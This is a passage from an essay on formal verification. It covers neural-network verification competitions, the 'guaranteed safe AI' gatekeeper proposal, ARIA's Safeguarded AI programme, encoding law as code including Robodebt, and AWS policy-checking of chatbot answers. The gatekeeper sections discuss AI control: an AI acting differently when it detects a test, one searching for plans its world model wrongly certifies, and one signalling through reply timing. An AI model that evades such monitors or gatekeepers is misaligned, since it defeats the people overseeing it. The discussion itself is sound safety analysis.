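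Formal verification is one way to supply part of this evidence. EASA published a report on it in 2023 with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier that has also contributed a problem set to VNN-COMP. The networks in that set use sensor readings taken during flight to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of the properties to check are that small changes in the readings don't change the estimate much, that certain changes always move it in the same direction, and that readings in a given range lead to an estimate in a given range. These properties are useful because an engineer can describe a sensible estimate without knowing exactly how long the part will last. In 2026 seven programs settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and refuting 17.

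The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers how a team develops a system and what evidence it keeps. This focus on process seems sensible given how ACAS Xu turned out. Even if all ten properties held, they would be a poor basis for approving an aircraft system, because most of what could go wrong in flight lies outside them. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that few had validated their methods in the real world.

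### Images have no specification

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so people can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. But to prove that a network recognizes pedestrians in camera images, someone would have to write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why people train networks for the job.

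Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They start with one photo p that the network labels correctly, as judged by a person, and choose a small number ε. They then prove that if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, the network gives the image x the same label as p. This protects against an attacker who adds faint noise to the photo to fool the network. It does not cover other photos, even one of the same pedestrian a step further to the left, since that changes many pixels by more than ε. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness, because a network can label a pedestrian as a lamp post in one photo and in every image within ε of it.

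Networks that allow such proofs also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories. If each pixel may change by 2 of its 255 brightness steps, one network labels 84% of the photos correctly and the verifier can prove robustness for 66%. For 8 steps, the figures for a similar network are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly.

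Other benchmarks describe changes that happen in real life. One covers movements of a camera in a room, and the best programs proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another puts an image-generating network in front of the one being verified. The generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the property is that the distance estimated from the generated image is close to the true one. This is much nearer to what a driver would care about, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the generator has become part of the world model.

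### The distance to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. These models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. The people who proposed the competition's benchmark for image-recognition transformers shrank its networks to only about 70,000 parameters so that verifiers would have a chance of solving the problems.

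Its one language benchmark involves two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs do not cover that step. For every test sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, converted them into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best programs proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for the other 662. Neither result applies directly to language, because a counterexample may not match any actual sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

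*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify a complete language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 test inputs, the method certified that shifting the numbers representing the input by at most 0.002 could not change the model's prediction of the next word. The researchers doubled their estimated bounds as a safety margin because tests had contradicted some certificates produced with a smaller margin. A margin chosen this way makes errors unlikely but does not prove that the certificates are correct.

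Faster verifiers and better bounds may well close much of the gap in size. Deciding what to prove would still be a problem because, as Dolcetti and colleagues note, properties are harder to define for generated text than for a label or a number. Robustness is the easiest property to carry over, but it would do little to stop the hospital chatbot from suggesting 50 milligrams to a patient who should get 5. The chatbot could be robust and still give that wrong dose however the doctor worded the question.

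## The proposal to prove AI safe against a model of the world

For AI systems that are far too large to verify, some researchers hope to get guarantees by checking what a system proposes to do instead of the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. The paper argues that tests cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour and the AI may behave differently when it detects a test. It notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around the safeguards within a day of its release.

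### From a proposed action to a certificate

The approach has three parts. The first is a world model, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns what might happen next. Since people rarely know the exact probabilities, it can return a set of probability distributions. The second is a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. The third is a verifier, which shows that the risk of an unacceptable outcome stays below some limit. In the strongest version, the verifier produces a certificate, a proof that a small proof checker can confirm.

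The AI can then act on the world only through a gatekeeper. It submits an action with a certificate, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the certificate is valid. Finding a proof may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes little. As with the railway timetable, nobody needs to understand how the AI came up with the plan.

The guarantee has this form:

For every world model m in the set M, P_m(harm) ≤ ε.

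Here P_m(harm) is the probability of harm under model m, and ε is the largest risk people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation.

### A dam with two gates

Suppose an AI operates a dam and a storm is due tonight. The AI proposes to keep the reservoir full until the storm arrives, so the power station can go on generating, and then open two gates. Either gate alone lets out enough water. The specification is that water never flows over the top of the dam, and the limit ε is one in a million.

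The engineers know that each gate sticks at most once in a thousand attempts, but they don't know the exact probability p. They also assume that the gates fail independently. The set M therefore contains one model for each p from 0 to 1/1,000. Water flows over the top only if both gates stick. The probability of this is p², which is at most one in a million in every model. The certificate is a formal version of this calculation, so the gatekeeper lets the plan through. If the plan had relied on a single gate, the best bound would have been one in a thousand, and the gatekeeper would have blocked it.

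But both gates might run on the same power cable, which the storm could bring down. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, such as this cable. The proof sets no limit on the risk in that case, so the worst possibility is that harm is certain:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

Without further argument, the bound is therefore about 1%, or 10,000 times the proved figure. The true risk may be much lower, since an omission doesn't always cause a flood, but showing this takes evidence from outside the proof. Lowering ε to one in a billion would barely change this bound, because nearly all of the 1% comes from the second term.

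The guarantee weakens as decisions are repeated. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a proof relative to the model supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is 1%, this lower bound falls to 37% after 100 steps. To keep it at 99% over a year of daily decisions, δ would have to be no more than about one in 36,000.

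### Wider sets of models and run-time monitoring

One remedy is for the engineers to widen the set of models to include ones in which the gates share a cable that fails with a probability of up to one in 10,000. The proved bound becomes about a hundred times weaker, but the set now leaves out less. If the chance of an important omission falls from 1% to 0.1%, the upper limit they can defend for the real dam's risk falls from about 1% to about 0.11%. With the wider set, the gatekeeper will reject the plan, and the AI will have to find a safer one, such as lowering the reservoir before the storm.

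Wider sets can also cover uncertainty about people. Nobody can predict where hikers will be along the river when the gates open, so the verifier can check the plan for every possible position and approve it only if the sirens sound early enough for anyone to climb out.

A set of models that is too wide is useless, however. If it includes models in which the dam may crack at any moment, no plan will pass. One participant in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly argued that if a world model cannot distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw, a cautious gatekeeper will never let any code run. Using a wide set makes up for some ignorance, but the people who build it still need to know a good deal about how the world works.

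Another remedy is run-time monitoring, in which a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. At the dam, it could check the power supply every minute and, if the cable fails, alert the staff to open a valve by hand. If the monitor and the backup deal with nine in ten of the problems the model omits, the 1% falls to about 0.1%. But "nine in ten" would be an estimate, and the warning could come too late.

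Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, describes a design that makes the proofs easier. The gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next couple of steps. At the dam, the gatekeeper would predict the next few minutes instead of the whole storm. The backup also needs a world model, but that model can be simpler and make weaker assumptions.

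### Physics, biology and people

Some of the 2024 paper's examples, such as medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, involve systems that are harder to model than a dam. For diagnosis, the specification is that the AI should "precisely diagnose diseases" and give effective treatment advice, and the world model is a model of the human body. Nobody has this specification or a model of the body in a form that a verifier could use.

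Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can only make estimates about physical systems. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software would not fail because of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

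Biology is harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell that scientists had simplified. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects on it could require simulating them for years. A simulation also requires data on the body's starting state, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Someone modelling a chatbot's effects on people would also not know whose minds to include, because an answer that is harmless to the person who asked may mislead strangers who see it on social media.

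Supporters reply that only narrow claims need to be proved. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had proposed with the physicist Max Tegmark that DNA-making machines should come with safety proofs. Critics took this to mean proving that a given DNA sequence is harmless to humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that they meant a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show that the machine cannot make any others, which requires a model of the machine but not of the human body.

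This is a good answer for sequences that the board has already reviewed. But a laboratory designing a new vaccine needs a sequence that isn't on any list, and the board would have to judge it without a proof. The 2024 paper was also more ambitious than Omohundro's reply suggests. One of its examples is an AI that uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

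Ammann defends a version of this with a deliberately cautious test. To show that a virus cannot infect humans, one could compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it enter a cell. The test would not require simulating a human body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a dangerous sequence might code for a toxin instead of a virus.

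Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the proof describes the actual machine, which might have a hidden fault or an altered chip. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. Someone would still have to inspect that hardware, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has no access to it.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects to the three-part design. Anyone who has a world model, a specification and a verifier must still convince others that the world model matches reality, so in his view the proposal has taken the problem and just "moved it around a bit". He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. At the dam, a good engineer would not have needed a proof to ask the important question, which was whether the gates could fail together.

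Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage if people can read the model. An inspector who sees that the dam calculation multiplies two probabilities would know to ask whether the gates share a cable, which could make them fail together.

The advantage shrinks if the world model is a neural network that has learned to predict from data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that such models can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but usually don't represent the assumptions, causes and operating limits that a safety claim depends on. The 2024 paper's scale of world models similarly puts a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom, causal models that human experts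 have fully audited higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics higher still.

Supporters also cite bridges, which became much safer even though engineers never had a perfect model of them. According to the paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4%. But an AI that tries millions of plans until one is certified may well find a plan that passes because the world model is wrong about it, whereas wind does not search for the weakest point in a bridge's design. The 1% in the dam example could then be far too low, even if the model is accurate for the plans an engineer would normally consider.

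Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan to work. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, so they suggest using sets of possible behaviours instead.

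Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring but has pointed out that it would be unnecessary with a real guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", because the theorem holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor is there in case the model is wrong.

### Manipulation

Ammann recommends the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One critic asked in response how anyone would build a cautious but usable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

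The 2024 paper offers a definition of harm as a starting point. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. This works for the hospital chatbot that suggests 50 milligrams instead of 5, because doctors know what the right dose would have done. The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to keep talking to it instead of phoning a friend, because people may disagree about what the default is and whether the user is worse off. Whether the chatbot's words are kind or manipulative may also depend on the user.

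Ammann's proposal avoids the question by leaving the AI almost no room to communicate. Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline. This is a choice between two messages, or one bit of information, which is too little to talk anyone into anything. With seven acceptable answers there would be eight possible messages, or three bits. (The AI must also have no other way of sending signals, such as varying how long it takes to reply.)

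The critic had anticipated this too, and asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of such tasks. Unlike some scheduling problems, explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient has no single best solution. Ammann accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains. That seems right, but the question about manipulation remains unanswered for any AI that people talk to.

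### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to develop AI that worked with a gatekeeper, demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

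Much of that plan has changed. Dalrymple stopped an £18 million machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that events ruled this out.

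Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* directs the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. The plan describes timely international consensus on gatekeepers as "less likely". This is a serious setback for the original idea, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. As Hatfield-Dodds notes, anyone can turn an AI that gives advice into one that acts by adding a simple loop of code.

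The new plan starts with cybersecurity, where the world is much easier to model. Engineers designed the processor and documented its rules, and they can state their assumptions about what an attacker can do. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, even on a crewed helicopter. The need has also become more urgent because, as Anthropic points out, AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration to be a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly depend on internet connections.

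So far the programme has mostly produced theory and groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on mathematical languages for world models and specifications. Some of these teams have finished. The work is meant to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Another team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. HASH is now running pilots with companies, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

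The cybersecurity projects are at an earlier stage. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, ARIA is offering teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software that a separate team will attack. ARIA had not announced the first winners by early December 2026. It also has not reported a gatekeeper controlling a real power grid or supply chain.

Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann sees specifications as the new bottleneck, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. The programme therefore also funds research on how people can find hidden assumptions and agree on acceptable risks. At the dam, those people would include customers who want cheap electricity from a full reservoir and families who live downstream.

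## Tax and benefit law written as computer code

Tax and benefit law seems to provide a ready-made specification for software. A statute sets out who pays or receives how much, and it has more authority than a specification written by an engineer because a parliament voted for it. If programmers could translate the statute faithfully into logic, they could prove that a government's software follows the law. People have been trying to do this since the 1980s, and it works much better for some parts of the law than for others.

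### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The Act was so new that no case law had built up around it, which made the task easier. Its first provision becomes roughly this rule:

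x is a British citizen if
x was born in the UK on date y,
y is on or after the day the Act came into force, and
a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK on date y.

Given the facts about Peter's birth and parents, the program works out whether he is a citizen and can explain how it got there.

The team had to keep revising this rule as they worked through the Act. A later subsection gives some children who are not citizens under the earlier ones a right to register, so the program had to record when each person became a citizen and under which subsection. The Act did not specify when citizenship began, so the team assumed it began on the date of birth. A man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and another section allows a child to become legitimate when its parents marry. Who someone's parents were could therefore depend on the date, so the team had to change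 every rule that used the word "parent".

The British citizenship rule for abandoned babies was harder to write as code. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the baby is a citizen until someone discovers, say, that both parents were tourists. In mathematics, a new fact never overturns a theorem. Rules that hold until an exception turns up are common in law, so a programming language for statutes needs a way to express them.

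The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program left these undefined and gave qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This keeps the logic correct, but somebody else must judge whether Peter is of good character. Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, though they stressed that they were applying rules mechanically and not simulating legal reasoning in general.

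### Catala and its exceptions

Catala is a programming language designed for tax and benefit law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko's *Catala* (2021) illustrates it with section 121 of the US tax code, which makes the profit from selling a home tax-free if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the tax-free amount to $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the limit to $500,000 for some married couples filing jointly and cancel the benefit for anyone who has used it in the past two years.

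In most programming languages, a programmer would test for the special cases first and put the general rule last. That reverses the order of the statute, so a lawyer would struggle to compare the two. In Catala, the code for each paragraph sits directly beneath the paragraph itself, in the same order:

limit = $250,000
exception, if the couple files jointly and meets the conditions: limit = $500,000

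When the program runs, it checks whether any exceptions apply. If none do, it uses the general rule. If two apply and neither has priority, it reports an error instead of choosing one. A couple with a profit of $400,000 would pay tax on $150,000 under the general rule and no tax under the exception. The program can also log which provision it used at each step, which could help where people have a right to an explanation.

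The team used a proof checker to show that the core of Catala's compiler preserves the meaning of the code. This took about a month of one person's time, during which they found that the theorem they first set out to prove was false. The proof covers the step from Catala to ordinary code, but no proof can cover the step from English to Catala, so lawyers and programmers work through the legal text together.

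The team found that in French government agencies, lawyers describe the rules in a long document, and programmers write code from it, often without looking at the statute. The description tends to be ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. With Catala, a programmer instead writes the code while a lawyer watches and checks each line. Four two-hour sessions covered only about 15% of section 121, because the group considered every situation that could arise.

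Writing a statute as code exposes questions that the statute leaves open. A surviving spouse can use the $500,000 limit for a sale up to two years after their spouse's death, and a programmer using Catala must specify what "two years" means. If the death was on 29 February 2024, the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March 2026, and someone has to choose between them even though tax law is one of the most precise areas of law.

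It is less clear how well lawyers can check the result. Merigoux and colleagues showed Catala code to 18 law students who had never programmed, after reversing a comparison so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven had spotted the error, so the other five had certified a program that was wrong. The team found this encouraging after a two-hour session, and the French students didn't know US tax law.

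Work on Catala also exposed an error in the French government's online benefits simulator. The team encoded the rules for family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the social security code and various decrees, and compared their program's results with the simulator's. The results matched in every test, but when the team read the simulator's source code, part of a public project called OpenFisca, they found that it applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, who are legally exempt. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error. Merigoux now leads the Catala project with the lawyer Liane Huttner and the researcher Marie Alauzen, and the project won a French award for interdisciplinary science in February 2026, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

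### Open texture

A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to a skateboard, an electric wheelchair or a delivery robot. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who made this example famous, called the problem open texture. A general word has clear cases and borderline cases, and its meaning doesn't settle the borderline ones, so someone with authority has to decide. Hart thought the problem arises because legislators cannot foresee every case, not because they draft carelessly. They may have no intention about the cases they never imagined. The clients who told Galois that they had never thought about how their system should behave were in the same position.

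Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but hardly anyone would think the ban on vehicles was meant to stop them. If Fuller was right, a programmer cannot always rely on a definition of "vehicle", however precise, because whether the rule applies may also depend on its purpose.

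Legislators use open-ended words like "reasonable" to leave decisions to judges. In US bankruptcy law, a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Most federal appeals courts require debtors to show that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Others use a more lenient test that lets judges weigh all the circumstances. The same debtor might get a different result in a different state.

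Code can handle this by treating hardship as an input, as Sergot and colleagues did with good character. A judge enters yes or no, and the program works out the rest, so a proof about the program would not cover whether there is hardship, which is what the debtor and the lender are arguing about. Tax law raises similar questions, such as which home is a person's "principal" residence under Section 121 if they spend half of each year in each of two homes.

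### When several people encode the same law

Even where the law is clear, people translate it into code differently. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 small teams to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into an online advice tool. Nine teams were made up of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists kinds of debt that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and, except in cases of undue hardship, student loans. No court disputes that each kind has to be considered separately, since a person can have several.

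Only two of the 15 tools got it right, one from each kind of team. Several teams thought fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. The law students mostly understood the excerpt, but their outlines for the programmers left gaps, and half of the students took no part in testing.

The law students recognized that "undue hardship" was open to interpretation, while none of the teams without a law student did. Five of the six teams with law students then defined the phrase more strictly to make it easier to program. Several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. Another tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have also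 allowed for small pleasures such as keeping a pet. These stricter definitions would discourage people from seeking relief that a court might grant, even though hardly anyone would call them bugs.

The participants were students who had at most five hours, so a company with lawyers, testers and several years would probably do better. Such a company should still worry that the participants did not notice their mistakes and that most were willing to put their tools on a public website.

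*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports another experiment, which measured how closely two translations of the same law match. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka, all taught the same method, encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked independently, 47% of their basic terms and 18% of their rules were the same. Some of the differences were only in wording, but matching terms and rules by meaning raised the figures only to 58% and 38%. In an earlier experiment with three coders, 4% of the terms and none of the rules matched before any such adjustment.

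On other sections, where the researchers monitored the work, about 97% of terms and about 97% of rules matched in meaning. This shows that people can learn to encode a law consistently, but not that they encode it correctly, because both groups could have learned the same misreading from their instructors. Low agreement can also be harmless, since "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same outcome.

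Even a speed limit, which looks like the easiest law to encode, leaves programmers with decisions to make. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to issue tickets based on a car's recorded speed during an hour-long commute. They had to decide, for example, whether staying slightly above the limit for ten minutes is one offence or 600, one for each second.

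### Robodebt

The law behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was precise enough to compute, but the software did not follow it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated data matching to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights.

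Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less half of any income above $200. Someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, with no income. The correct total is 13 × $500 = $6,500.

Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, or $1,000 each. The benefit for a fortnight comes to $500 − ½ × ($1,000 − $200) = $100, or $1,300 for the 13 fortnights. The government demands the other $5,200 back, although the person was entitled to it.

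An engineer could prove that this program divides by 26, applies the formula and subtracts correctly for every possible income. The proof would be valid, but the program would still produce a false debt because its specification wrongly assumes that everyone earns the same amount every fortnight.

Trying to prove a different theorem, that the averaged debt equals the legal debt for every possible pattern of income, would have exposed the problem. A solver would have found a counterexample like this one almost immediately. Ordinary tests might have missed it, because averaging works for people with steady jobs. In this example, it also works for someone who claims all year and whose income varies but stays between $200 and $1,200, because the formula is a straight line in that range. It goes wrong when income crosses those limits, or when people earned most of their money before they claimed.

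But nobody needed a solver to see this. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many welfare recipients have no stable income. A counterexample would not have supplied the missing fortnightly figures either. The government would have had to get those by collecting payslips or asking employers, but it left people to find old payslips and disprove their debts.

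The dispute took more than six years to settle. In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The first class action began the same month. A year later, the government agreed to repay $751 million in unlawfully collected debts and add $112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Murphy approved the agreement in 2021. A royal commission published a scathing report in 2023, and the law firm Gordon Legal then appealed the settlement, adding new claims.

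The government and the claimants reached a second agreement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the compensation at $475 million, on top of the earlier payments and refunds, with up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share the compensation, an average of $3,800 each. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice been pursued for a debt of more than $14,000. Gordon Legal expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

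### Language models that translate tax law

A person with a tax question can ask a language model for the answer directly. Alternatively, the model can translate the statute and the person's circumstances into logic, and a solver can calculate the answer. The solver makes no arithmetic mistakes and applies every relevant exception in the translation, but if the translation misstates the law or the facts, the solver will still calculate from it.

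*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compares these approaches on a standard set of tax cases, using Prolog as Sergot and colleagues did. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than other models both at answering directly and at translating the statutes and the case into Prolog. But when the researchers supplied correct translations of the statutes and of similar cases, so that the model only had to translate the new case, models without the extra reasoning did consistently better. This suggests that experts could translate a statute carefully once and use a fairly simple model to translate the facts of each case.

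The model can still get those facts wrong, for example by leaving out a couple's passing remark that they file jointly. Its scores on public test cases may also overstate its ability, because it may have seen the answers in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) accounts for this possible contamination when evaluating models on tax law.

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, October 2026) describes a system that translates tax forms, rather than statutes, into code. A language model writes a program with one component for each cell of the form. The system checks the components against human-written returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and the model repairs the code for any cell that is wrong. The best language model on its own was 66% accurate. The full system got every cell right on 51 returns that it had not used for repairs.

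This is a large improvement, but it is a test result, not a proof. If 5% of all returns came out wrong, a random sample of 51 would contain no errors about 7% of the time. The researchers also score the output against the human-written returns, so a mistake in how those returns apply the law could go unnoticed.

A tax form is also much easier to translate than a statute, because officials have already settled many of the law's ambiguities and divided its rules into numbered boxes. A model's translation of section 121 itself would have to specify when two years from 29 February end and which of two homes is the principal one. Comparing its output with more tax returns would show how other people had answered those questions, but if a taxpayer disagreed, a court would have to decide.

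## Checking a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy

A company can decide what its own refund rules mean, whereas a programmer who encodes a statute can't decide what the statute means, so company policies are a promising place to apply formal verification to a chatbot's answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a service for this, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) describes it as letting customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs". The service proves something about every answer it approves, but two of the steps leading to the proof are carried out by language models, which make mistakes.

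### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. A language model reads the staff handbook and turns it into variables, each with a description in English, and rules such as this one:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks the chatbot whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). A solver then searches for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the claim follows from the rules and premises.

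The service can return several findings:

- **Valid:** the claim is true in every situation that fits the rules and premises.
- **Invalid:** the claim is false in every such situation.
- **Satisfiable:** the claim is true in some of these situations and false in others, usually because the answer leaves out a condition.
- **Impossible:** no situation fits, because the premises contradict the rules or the rules contradict each other.

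It can also report that the text is too complex, that it has no variables for the text's subject, or that the translation is ambiguous. To detect ambiguity, it has three language models translate each exchange separately, and the solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default all three must agree, according to An, Bayless and colleagues' paper on the system, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

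| Step | Done by | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the policy document into rules | A language model, with optional vetting by people | Statistical, plus human judgement |
| Turn the question and answer into premises and a claim | Three language models | Statistical |
| Compare the three translations | A solver | Proof that they agree, not that they are right |
| Check the claim against the rules | A solver | Proof |

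AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction, describing the solver's step as "mathematically sound" and warning that translation "may contain errors". One error listed in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* is reading "2 years" as tenureMonths = 2. The solver would then check the answer correctly, but for someone who had worked there for two months. A mistranslation can also make the system approve a wrong answer, for example if 18 weeks of service became 18 months.

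Three models can make the same mistake, and AWS's service would then report full confidence. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, tests a related safeguard on two Texas legal codes. The method translates a provision into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The paper describes agreement as evidence of a faithful translation, and AWS's confidence score seems to be the same kind of evidence.

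The proof also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service might mark the claim as valid, though it would probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate.

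Premises can even come from the chatbot's own answer. An and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park," which is split into the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the claim that the visitor can enter. The claim may follow from the premise even if the visitor doesn't have the money. A chatbot's answer can therefore be approved by a proof that assumes a fact the chatbot invented about the customer.

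### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the system with a park's admission policy:

- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee.
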